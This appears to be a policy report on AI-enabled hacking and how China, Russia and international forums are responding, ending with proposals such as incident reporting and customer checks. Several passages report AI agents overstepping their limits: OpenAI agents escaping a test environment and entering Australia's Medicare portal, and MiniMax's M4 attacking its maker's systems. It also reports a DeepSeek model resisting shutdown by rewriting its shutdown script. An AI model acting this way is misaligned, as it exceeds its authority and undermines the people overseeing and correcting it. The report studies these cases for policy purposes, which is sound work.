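Cary and Del Rosso cite an average of nine days between a flaw's report and its patch in 2018–19. A two-day deadline for reporting flaws to the Chinese government would leave it about seven days with each flaw before the patch. With 2,000 flaws a year, the government would have about 38 unpatched flaws to choose from on a typical day. If AI raised the number of flaws to 20,000 a year, it would have about 380, unless AI also helped software makers patch them faster.

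### The "Chinese Mythos"

China was trying to automate hacking long before Anthropic announced Mythos. *Robot Hacking Games* (Cary, 2021) describes government-backed contests for programs that find, exploit and patch flaws by themselves. The contests began in 2017, a year after DARPA held a similar one in the United States. Zhou Hongyi, the founder of the security company Qihoo 360, called the technology an "assassin's mace", a Chinese term for a weapon that lets a weaker side beat a stronger one. In 2017 he also said that vulnerabilities were "important strategic resources" that "should stay in China".

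Zhou's company now makes the best-known Chinese rival to Mythos. In early 2026, its subsidiary 360 Digital Security Group said an AI agent had found close to 1,000 previously unknown flaws, including some in Microsoft Office, according to Insurance Journal's *China's 360 Hunts Software Flaws With AI, Echoing Mythos* (2026). In June, Zhou presented two new tools at a Beijing conference, Tulongfeng for finding flaws and Yitianzhen for automating defence.

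The claims about Tulongfeng come from the company. TechRadar's *Chinese cybersecurity company 360 unveils “China's version of Mythos”* (2026) reports that Zhou said Tulongfeng had found 3,432 flaws and that the Chinese government had confirmed 105 of them, or about 3 per cent. The rest might be real flaws that nobody has checked yet, or duplicates and mistakes. The government must have seen the 105 to confirm them, but it is unclear whether the software's makers have.

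Outsiders have already found problems with 360's earlier claims. OODA Loop's *Chinese Cybersecurity Firm’s AI Hacking Claims Draw Comparisons to Claude Mythos* notes that some of the flaws 360 says it found are disputed or credited to other researchers. It also notes that experts think 360's system speeds up separate stages of the search for flaws but doesn't match the reasoning that Anthropic claims for Mythos.

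Zhou himself put the best Chinese models 20 to 30 per cent behind the best American ones, without saying how he measured this. He wants to make up the difference by combining weaker models with specialist tools and human expertise. The Decoder's *Chinese cybersecurity firm builds AI tools to rival Mythos* quotes him as saying, "We cannot afford to wait." This approach could work, since a well-organised team of agents found far more flaws than separate agents in Anthropic's experiment. But there are no published independent tests of Tulongfeng like those of Mythos. The best evidence that China can build such a system comes instead from AISI's tests of Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro.

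### Fear of Mythos, and of the NSA

Zhou has been the most outspoken Chinese figure on Mythos. He called it a "cyber nuclear weapon", according to Red Hot Cyber's *China responds to the Anthropic Mythos* (2026). Quartz (2026) reports that he told the conference such a weapon "cannot be held only by others". He was also launching a product, and the more frightening Mythos seems, the more Chinese agencies will want their own equivalent.

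Chinese officials have said less in public. A Reuters story carried by AsiaOne, *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), describes Beijing as worried that models like Mythos can "turbocharge cyberattacks". An official Chinese reaction to reports that the NSA uses Mythos is harder to find. Graham Webster, who studies Chinese technology policy at Stanford, doubts that such models change Beijing's position much. In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (2026), he argues that China was already very vulnerable to American spying and sabotage, so AI only makes it vulnerable in a new way.

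Beijing has accused the NSA of hacking for years. In its most detailed recent accusation, on 19 October 2025, it said the agency had hacked the National Time Service Center in Xi'an, which keeps China's official time. Banks, power grids and phone networks need accurate time, so an attacker who altered it could cause widespread disruption.

The MSS said the NSA first broke into staff members' foreign-made phones in March 2022 through a flaw in the phones' messaging service. From April 2023, it said, the NSA used stolen passwords to get into the centre's computers, and later used 42 hacking tools to explore its networks and try to reach the timing system. CNCERT published a technical report naming some of the tools and explaining how they hid their traffic. The US embassy in Beijing did not address the details and accused China of being the more active hacker.

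CNCERT's report gives fairly believable evidence of an intrusion, but weaker evidence of who was responsible. One of its arguments is that a tool resembled DanderSpritz, an NSA hacking platform. The Shadow Brokers published DanderSpritz in 2017, so other hackers have had years to copy it. Independent investigators would need to examine the centre's computers to settle the matter, and Beijing has not announced that any have done so.

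It is still quite plausible that the NSA did it. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden showed that the agency had broken into the networks of Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company. Beijing's case is weakest on motive, because an intruder exploring a timing system could be collecting intelligence or preparing sabotage, and China reported no damage.

The accusation shows how Beijing would probably interpret finding one of the NSA's AI agents in a Chinese network, although it had nothing to do with AI and the alleged intrusion took place well before Mythos. Qihoo 360, the company that says China needs its own Mythos, also helped a government agency accuse the NSA in 2022 of hacking a university in Xi'an.

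### Why Beijing still allows open models

Beijing lets companies give away models that can hack, which seems strange if it fears AI hacking. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025) found that state support had helped open-weight models to spread, but warned that this support might not last. In July 2026, analysts told the South China Morning Post that the rules could soon change (Shen, 2026, *China’s AI rise is powered by open-weight models*).

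China benefits greatly from open models. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) quotes DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, as saying that China has only 5 per cent of America's computing power. Publishing models gets developers elsewhere to improve them, and lets Chinese chipmakers design their chips around them. Ministries and the military can also run the models on secret data without depending on a foreign company. European governments wanted the same independence after the June shutdown.

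Chinese experts also play down the danger. A senior engineer at Zhipu, the company behind the GLM models, told Cheung and Wang that most people lack the computing power to use a top model on a scale that threatens national security, and that the United States has better models anyway. Webster argues that skill matters too, since Mythos found its famous flaws when used by an expert team with Anthropic's computers.

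This argument applies to large searches for zero-days but not to ordinary intrusions, which a gang can attempt cheaply with an open model on rented computers. Many Chinese companies presumably have defences weak enough for some of those attempts to succeed.

Beijing may also expect the Americans to run into trouble first, as Webster reports several Chinese experts told him. It could then see what goes wrong and block its own companies' next release. This plan is weak because China is now close behind the United States at hacking, and nobody can recall a model that people have already downloaded.

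At the World AI Conference in July, Xi Jinping called for China to "encourage open source and openness", which many people took as an endorsement of open models. But Webster notes that Xi's next point was about ensuring "security and controllability", and that he ended by asking for better protection against loss of control.

Some Chinese scholars want to sort models by risk. Chen Bing of Nankai University proposes three tiers. Basic models would only need to be registered, the most advanced would need a security assessment and face export controls, and those that affect national security would normally stay closed. Huang Li goes further and would forbid companies to publish any model that could be used to find system vulnerabilities. Taken literally, this ban would cover nearly every good programming model, because a model that can repair code can usually find flaws in it.

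### Controls that leave the door open

On 16 October the commerce and science ministries published draft export controls on 23 AI technologies. The commerce ministry said the controls were partly meant to prevent misuse, including by AI systems that write and modify malware on their own.

The exemptions don't fit that purpose very well. Foreigners could still use Chinese models through websites and apps, and the controls wouldn't cover anything already published. New open-source releases would get automatic licences, according to *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026). These are the main ways a foreign hacker would get hold of a Chinese model. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) lists what the draft would ban. It covers the export of core technology from models trained on sensitive national data, and from agents that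 serve defence, government or critical infrastructure, so the draft does more to protect China's secrets than to keep other countries safe from Chinese models.

It also gives Beijing a way to stop releases later. Companies had to register certain technology transfers immediately, before the rules were final, and a state-linked account said within a week that DeepSeek and MiniMax had done so for their open models. The Straits Times column *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) concluded that Beijing was showing it could stop the outflow without actually stopping it.

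In August, Webster asked whether Chinese officials would accept the release of a model as capable as Mythos. The release of Kimi K3.1 Pro suggests they would, at least if the model's maker first reduces its ability to write exploits.

Companies have since become more careful. On 3 December DeepSeek published a policy requiring separate approvals for its online service and its downloadable files, so a model can be approved for online use but not for download. *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) adds that the company will compare each new model with the strongest one that people can already download, and with the best closed models. The first comparison makes sense because publishing a model no better than an existing one adds little danger. But if every company went 10 per cent beyond the last open model, ability would nearly double in seven releases without any company looking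 reckless.

MiniMax's handling of its new model, M4, is the clearest example of a company acting on cyber risk. According to MiniMax, the only source for these claims, M4 found many serious, previously unknown flaws in open-source software, broke published encryption schemes that nobody was known to have broken, and attacked the company's own systems during testing. *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters* (Ma, 2026) reports that MiniMax removed some abilities from the public version and will offer them only to a small number of approved Chinese research institutions, which it has not named. Anthropic did something similar with Mythos and Fable.

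Cyber risk has changed what some Chinese companies publish, but it has not yet led Beijing to stop open releases. The government may have contributed to the companies' caution. In July, Reuters reported that the commerce ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu to discuss limits on the most advanced models.

### Caution about losing control

On 3 November, China's economic planning agency said the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards covering the whole life of an AI system, the Chinese news site ifeng reported. The State Council, China's cabinet, had already listed an AI law in its plans in 2023, and the legislature amended the Cybersecurity Law in October 2025 to cover AI. The agency did not say in the announcement what the new law would require of a company that wants to publish a model with strong hacking skills.

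The same month, *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay titled *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* The essay warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet.

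A test by Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety, soon gave the warning some support. Concordia found in late November that a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its shutdown script in 40 per cent of trials without outside safeguards and in 12 per cent with them. Such safeguards run on the provider's computers, so they don't protect people who download the model.

But the *Qiushi* essay is not a law, and officials who fear losing control of AI won't necessarily cut back on hacking research. They might want to close the most capable models to the public while giving the MSS full use of them.

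### What is known about Russia

Russia's best-documented policy is to depend less on foreign technology. A March 2022 decree barred state bodies and state companies from using foreign software on their most important infrastructure, starting in January 2025. Vladimir Putin later ordered the government and Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, to work with China on AI. In November 2025 he said Russia could not accept critical dependence on foreign AI. All of this happened before Anthropic announced Mythos.

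Russia may be moving towards China's approach to software flaws. In July 2025 its parliament rejected a bill to legalise ethical hacking, partly because researchers would have told companies in hostile countries about flaws in their products. Russian media reported in December that a new draft would require researchers to report flaws to the security services. If the draft became law, the FSB would have access to flaw reports in Russia much as the MSS does in China.

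There is good evidence that Russian spies use AI, including Anthropic's account of the thefts from European drone makers. In July 2025, Ukraine's computer emergency team described malware that used Qwen, an open-weight model from Alibaba, to generate the commands it ran. The team linked the malware with moderate confidence to Russian military intelligence. By publishing its models, China has therefore already helped Russia at least a little, and Kimi K3.1 Pro could help it much more. There is no public evidence that Russia has built anything like Mythos itself.

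Russia also accuses the NSA of hacking. In June 2023 the FSB said that the agency had infected thousands of iPhones in Russia with Apple's help. The Russian security company Kaspersky had found the same kind of spyware on its employees' phones, and later published a detailed analysis showing that it used four zero-days. Kaspersky's findings are strong evidence of an intrusion, but the company did not name a culprit. Apple denied helping anyone, and the FSB published no proof that Apple had.

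There is very little evidence of any Russian policy on Mythos or the NSA's use of it. Commentary in state-aligned media such as RT is much weaker evidence than official documents. A pundit who calls Mythos an American weapon may be repeating a government line or just filling airtime, and either way the comment doesn't show what Russia's agencies are doing.

### Copying America, or following older plans?

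| Response | When it began | Judgement |
|---|---|---|
| China's two-day reporting rule | 2021 | China's own course, since the US has no such general duty |
| Chinese AI tools for finding flaws | 2017 | An older plan that followed an American contest, now sold as an answer to Mythos |
| China's public accusations against the NSA | Years before Mythos | An older practice, similar to American reports on Chinese hackers |
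| China's draft AI export controls | October 2026 | An old method, with different rules from America's |
| Limits on Chinese open models | December 2026 for DeepSeek's policy and M4 | Similar to Anthropic's approach, and probably influenced by it |
| Russia's technological self-reliance | Before 2022 | An older plan, driven largely by sanctions and war |

The export controls are the hardest to classify. Beijing had used the same catalogue of restricted technologies in 2020, when Washington was trying to force the sale of TikTok, so the idea need not have come from Mythos. Beijing's draft also exempts online access, which Washington's June order restricted. Beijing asked for public comments on its draft, which Washington had not done for its order.

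## Can governments agree on limits?

Governments have already agreed on some limits, such as leaving one another's critical infrastructure alone in peacetime, but most of the rules are voluntary and few mention AI. A treaty to count or ban AI hacking tools is very unlikely, because nobody could check whether states were obeying it. Governments are more likely to agree on which targets are off limits and how quickly to report an accident.

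### Eleven promises and a veto

In 2015, experts from 20 governments, including those of the United States, China and Russia, agreed on eleven voluntary norms for how states should behave online. The UN General Assembly then called on every member to follow them. Under the norms, states should not damage another country's critical infrastructure, attack the emergency teams that respond to computer incidents, or knowingly let anyone use their territory for wrongful hacking. They should also help countries under attack, encourage the reporting of vulnerabilities and try to stop malicious tools from spreading, but none of the norms forbids spying.

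The norms don't name particular technologies, so a state that cuts off a foreign city's power with AI agents breaks the same promise as one that uses human hackers. The norm on malicious tools is less useful. Kimi K3.1 Pro, for example, is a general-purpose model, so Beijing can reasonably say that letting a company publish it doesn't spread malicious tools.

There is no set penalty for breaking a norm. In July 2026, Iran told a UN meeting that the United States and Israel had launched more than 100 cyberattacks a day on its infrastructure during their military attacks in February, according to the automatic transcript of the United Nations' *Substantive Plenary Session of the new Global Mechanism* (2026). The count is Iran's, and its own record is uneven, because hackers linked to its Revolutionary Guards broke into equipment at American water companies in 2023.

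The meeting was part of the Global Mechanism, the UN's first permanent forum on computer security since talks began in 1998, according to Digital Watch's *UN kicks off Global Mechanism on ICT security, road ahead murky*. The forum replaced a temporary working group that finished in July 2025. It is open to all 193 member states and holds a full session each year and a review conference every five years.

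The UN forum on ICT security decides by consensus, which gives every state a veto, as EU Cyber Direct's *The permanent turn of the UN Global Mechanism on ICT Security* points out. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs insists that there can be "no exception" to this rule. States have also blocked 50 of the 92 outside organisations that applied to take part, without having to give reasons.

Russia called for legally binding agreements at the July session, according to namib.online's *Substantive work of the UN Global Mechanism has commenced* (2026). Global Partners Digital (2025), a digital rights organisation, reports that Russia and Iran had pushed for a treaty throughout the earlier talks, while many other states wanted to discuss how existing law applies. Neither side can outvote the other, so a treaty is unlikely to come from this forum.

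The old working group had no mandate to deal with AI, although its final report mentioned the need to secure AI systems and their training data, according to IISD, a Canadian think tank. The new forum can take up AI, and its chair, Egriselda López of El Salvador, also co-chairs the UN's separate dialogue on AI governance. But members disagree about how far to go. In July the Netherlands warned that language models help attackers find zero-days, while New Zealand wanted the forum only to build a shared understanding of what AI means for cybersecurity. Two smaller groups meant to do more technical work were due to first meet on 7–11 December.

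### Spyware sellers and ransomware gangs

Smaller groups of countries have made more specific rules. Britain and France launched the Pall Mall Process in 2024 to deal with companies that sell hacking tools, such as spyware for phones. More than 20 states have backed its voluntary code of practice, under which governments should control exports, buy only from responsible sellers and supervise their own agencies' use of the tools. Israel, home to some of the best-known sellers, did not sign the founding declaration, nor did China or Russia. The code would probably cover a company that sold an AI agent specifically for break-ins, but it is a poor fit for a general model like GPT-6.2 Astra, because hacking is only one of the model's many uses.

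The Counter Ransomware Initiative, which the United States started in 2021, has around 70 members. They share intelligence, help one another after attacks and try to trace ransom payments. In 2023 most of them promised that their central governments would not pay ransoms. They have also run a project on using AI against ransomware, but have no rules for AI models. Russia, where many ransomware gangs are based, is not a member.

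The UN cybercrime convention is the only one of these agreements that would be legally binding. Seventy-two states signed it when it opened for signature in October 2025, including China, Russia and Britain but not the United States. It takes effect after 40 states ratify it. Members must make hacking a crime and help one another collect electronic evidence. Human rights groups fear that repressive governments will use that help against dissidents.

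The convention applies to a criminal who uses an AI agent to break into a network, because it covers illegal access by any method. It is much less likely to apply to whoever supplied the model. Its offence of supplying hacking tools covers programs designed or adapted "primarily" for crime, which does not describe a general-purpose model such as Claude. Illegal access must also be intentional, so the offence does not cover cases where an agent breaks into a network without anyone intending it to.

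### Why nobody can count models

New START, the nuclear treaty between the United States and Russia that expired in February 2026, limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads and allowed 18 on-site inspections a year. Inspectors could check the warhead limit because a missile is large, expensive and in one place. An AI model is a set of files, so a state can delete one copy in front of an inspector and keep another hidden on a few drives.

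An inspector who found a model would still have to work out what its owner used it for. The technology is dual-use, so the inspector could learn this only from the records of each operation. No spy agency will hand those over, because they would reveal its targets and its zero-days. Pakistan told the UN forum that military and intelligence operations now use ordinary commercial hardware and software, which makes non-proliferation "exceptionally challenging", according to the UN transcript.

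Export controls have already run into this problem. In 2013 the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of about 40 countries that coordinate their controls, added "intrusion software" to its list. Security researchers protested that they might need a licence to report a flaw to someone abroad, and members did not agree on exemptions for such reports until the end of 2017. The German Marshall Fund argues that groups like this have too many members and update their lists too slowly to keep up with AI. Downloadable models trail the best closed ones by a few months, so taking four years to fix a rule is too slow.

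Counting chips is more promising, because training a frontier model takes many chips, and the data centres that house them are too big to hide easily. It could help enforce a limit on training, but it wouldn't reveal hacking, which takes much less computing power. A full AI attack on a practice network can cost less than $50.

However, states can limit how they use weapons without counting them. The laws of war protect hospitals without limiting how many rifles an army may own. Similarly, states can promise not to hack hospitals, power grids or nuclear command systems, whatever tools they have. Victims can do much of the verification, because hospital staff will notice when their systems stop working. They then need to find out who was responsible, but small states can get help with that. Tonga told the UN that it had worked with Australia and New Zealand to attribute a 2025 attack on its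 health ministry to an affiliate of a known ransomware group.

The best test of this idea is the 2015 agreement between Barack Obama and Xi Jinping not to steal trade secrets by hacking for commercial gain. The security company FireEye found that Chinese intrusions fell sharply, but the fall began in 2014, before the agreement. By 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking it. The promise may have helped for a while, probably because China also feared sanctions and was already reorganising its military hackers.

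Limits on which targets states may attack are weakest against a state that breaks into a system and waits. Nothing stops working, so the victim may not know that anyone is there.

### Less time to judge intent

An invented example shows how faster intrusions could lead a government to mistake spying for sabotage. A power company finds foreign AI agents in its network, and its government thinks it equally likely that they are spying or preparing to cut off the power. Investigators make one useful finding a day, such as that the agents copied contracts and left the control systems alone. Suppose that each finding is twice as likely if the agents are spying. It then halves the odds of an attack, so after *n* findings the chance is

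1 / (1 + 2^*n*)

After one day of investigation, the government puts the chance that the intruder is preparing an attack at 33 per cent, and after four days at 6 per cent. If it would retaliate at anything above 10 per cent, four days of investigation are enough to prevent retaliation. But if it believes that the agents could cut off the power tomorrow, it has to decide while the estimate is still 33 per cent, and it retaliates against an intruder that was only spying.

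The International Committee of the Red Cross warned the UN forum in July that AI will make cyber operations during armed conflict faster and larger, and listed "uncontrolled escalation" among the risks. Governments already tend to assume the worst during armed conflict.

The danger is probably smaller than the example suggests. AI speeds up investigators too, and four findings in one day would also bring the chance down to 6 per cent. A government can remove an intruder without deciding what the intruder wanted. Governments have also shown restraint before. In 2024 American agencies said that a Chinese group, Volt Typhoon, had got into American infrastructure networks to be able to disrupt them in a crisis. The American government responded with public warnings and a court-approved operation to clean infected routers, and did not retaliate with force.

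Volt Typhoon moved slowly, so the US government had months to decide how to respond. A government that lets AI agents respond automatically gives up much of that time. Automatic systems should therefore be able to disconnect an intruder but not to attack the country the intruder seems to come from.

### The Medicare portal

In 2026 governments also had to consider that an intrusion might have been unintentional. The German Marshall Fund mentions that agents from OpenAI broke out of a closed testing environment and hacked another company. Another OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. These agents went beyond what anyone had authorised while pursuing their assigned tasks.

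The Medicare intrusion did little direct damage. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent reached patient records, personal information or passwords. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that the Australian government said the agent had accessed both public and non-public files. The government was angriest about how long it took to find out.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the delay from almost 100 pages of government emails and texts:

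| Date | What happened | Days since the intrusion |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent, which OpenAI was using internally, enters the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | By this date, OpenAI's security team has documented the incident | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an address meant for tip-offs from the public | 83 |
| 11 September | Staff at Services Australia, which runs Medicare, notice the email | 84 |
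| 15 September | They confirm the vulnerability | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and national cyber officials know by now | 92 |

OpenAI was responsible for most of the delay. It took nearly two months to notice what its agent had done and four more weeks to tell anyone in Australia. The Australian government then took nine days to tell the prime minister's office.

Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said notification of the intrusion had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*). He described it in a speech at the UN and complained directly to Sam Altman, and three other government systems may also have been affected (Hollingworth, 2026, *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”*). The government set up a taskforce, ordered a rapid review and now has a stronger case for the AI safety law it wants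 to introduce in 2027.

### Who answers for an agent?

International law is little help to Australia. Under rules the UN's International Law Commission set out in 2001, a state is responsible for its own agencies, and for private people who act on its instructions or under its direction or control. OpenAI is a private company, and nobody has suggested that the US government told OpenAI's agent to look at Australian medical statistics. The fact that OpenAI is American does not by itself make the United States responsible for the intrusion.

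A state can be responsible for what it fails to do. In 1949 the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible after mines in its waters damaged two British warships, because Albania must have known about the mines and did not warn anyone. A government that learned of an intrusion by one of its AI companies and kept quiet might be in a similar position, although states disagree about how far the duty to warn applies online. The duty does not help if the company hasn't told its own government.

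The answer would be different for a spy agency, because a state is responsible for its agencies even when they exceed their orders. If an NSA AI agent moved from a foreign ministry's network into a hospital's without being told to, the United States would still be responsible. Australia would then have to show that the intrusion broke international law. France says that hacking into another country's systems can violate its sovereignty, but Britain has argued that international law has no specific rule against this.

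States could agree to take responsibility for their companies' AI, as they already do for their companies' activities in space under the Outer Space Treaty of 1967. A later convention requires payment for damage, and the Soviet Union paid Canada three million Canadian dollars after a Soviet satellite scattered radioactive debris there in 1978. A similar rule for AI would give the US government a strong reason to supervise OpenAI closely. But the United States would also have to pay most of the compensation, so it is unlikely to agree. Australia can act sooner by requiring companies that do business there to report intrusions by their own AI agents.

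### Five proposals

| Proposal | Who must join | What others could check | Effect on criminals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coalition urged at the G7 | The US, its allies and leading AI companies | Tests of members' models | Small while strong models from elsewhere are free to download |
| Manchester Compact | The G20, including the US, China and Russia | Tests of models and companies' reports | Potentially large, if it covers downloadable models |
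| US–China talks | Two governments | Whether the other side answers, and whether its story fits the evidence | Almost none |
| Shared incident reporting | AI companies and the governments that receive reports | Companies' reports against victims' records | Indirect, through faster repairs |
| Customer checks | Every company that runs capable models for others | Audits and test accounts | Real for hosted models, none for downloaded ones |

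A US-led coalition is the easiest option to set up. Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called for one to shape international AI rules at a G7 lunch in France on 17 June, five days after the US government's order against Anthropic. Amodei also wanted cooperation on AI's dangers in hacking, bioterrorism and intelligence, according to a CNBC source cited by PYMNTS. Sam Altman of OpenAI wanted an international forum for testing. The Next Web's *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition* reports that no binding commitments followed.

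Axios' *Trump and AI CEOs discuss global AI rules* (2026) reports that OpenAI's Chris Lehane told reporters common standards could be a "pathway" to continued access to frontier models. Allies who had just lost access to Mythos had an obvious reason to be interested. *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7* (Bitter, 2026) describes how the G7 leaders agreed to share impartial evaluations of AI models and to exchange information through their existing group of cyber experts. Members could check this fairly easily because Britain and the United States already test models together.

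The companies would also be helping to write the rules they have to follow. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) recommends accepting the companies' offer but giving governments and civil society a part in setting the standards. The bigger weakness is that China is not a member. Members can download a Chinese model and test it without permission, but they can't stop its maker from publishing the next one. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) also reports that twenty-nine countries have signed an agreement to create China's World AI Cooperation Organization.

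Britain wants to bring both sides into one agreement. *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, pitched the country as an "honest broker" in September. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) sets out four aims for a "Manchester Compact": humans should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers should report risks and incidents quickly, independent experts should check developers' work, and AI should stay out of the hands of "bad actors". AISI is to publish proposed standards before the next G20 meeting in Miami, and Britain is offering its expertise to other countries.

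These aims concern companies much more than spies. No government regards its own intelligence service as a bad actor, so all of them could sign the compact and carry on hacking. The compact could affect criminals if China agreed to test its companies' models before publication, but that may come too late. The Manchester summit is in November 2027, and the NCSC expects downloadable models to match the Astra models' hacking ability that year. Burnham's timetable could also shift, as Barker (2026) suggests in *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* Britain is putting an international agreement ahead of its own AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026), so it will be asking others to accept duties that it has not yet imposed at home.

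The United States and China made a narrower start in September, when they agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI, with the next exchange due by November, and to open a channel for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which match closely except that Washington calls the technology "super intelligence". The two governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026).

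A channel like this suits accidents like the Medicare one. If an American company's agent got into a Chinese power grid, Washington could tell Beijing before it mistook the intrusion for an NSA operation. Beijing would have reason to doubt the message, since Washington might say the same thing to cover for real spying, but the company could support it with the agent's records. The channel also works only if the other side answers. China's defence minister refused a call from his American counterpart after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in 2023. The channel would do nothing about gangs, and neither government is likely to use it to admit to a spying operation.

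Incident reporting requires the least trust between governments. If OpenAI had been required to report the Medicare intrusion within 24 hours of documenting it, Australia would have known four weeks sooner. The rest of the delay came before OpenAI documented the intrusion, so companies would also need to monitor their agents closely enough to notice such incidents. Britain's planned cybersecurity law sets a 24-hour deadline for reporting serious attacks, but it applies to the organisations attacked and would not make a foreign AI company report what its own agent had done. Governments would also need a better place to send reports than a public inbox. The UN already keeps a directory of officials to contact in a crisis, which AI companies' home governments could use to pass on a warning.

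Customer checks would do the most against criminals now. A provider that asked for proof of employment might have exposed the hackers who told Claude they worked for security firms, and the amateur who used commercial AI services to break into 600 firewalls might have had to find another supplier. Auditors could test the checks by trying to open accounts under false names. Strict checks would also shut out some honest researchers, especially in poor countries, who have no well-known employer to vouch for them. Every provider would have to take part, because a criminal whom Anthropic turns away can go to DeepSeek or download a model without any check.
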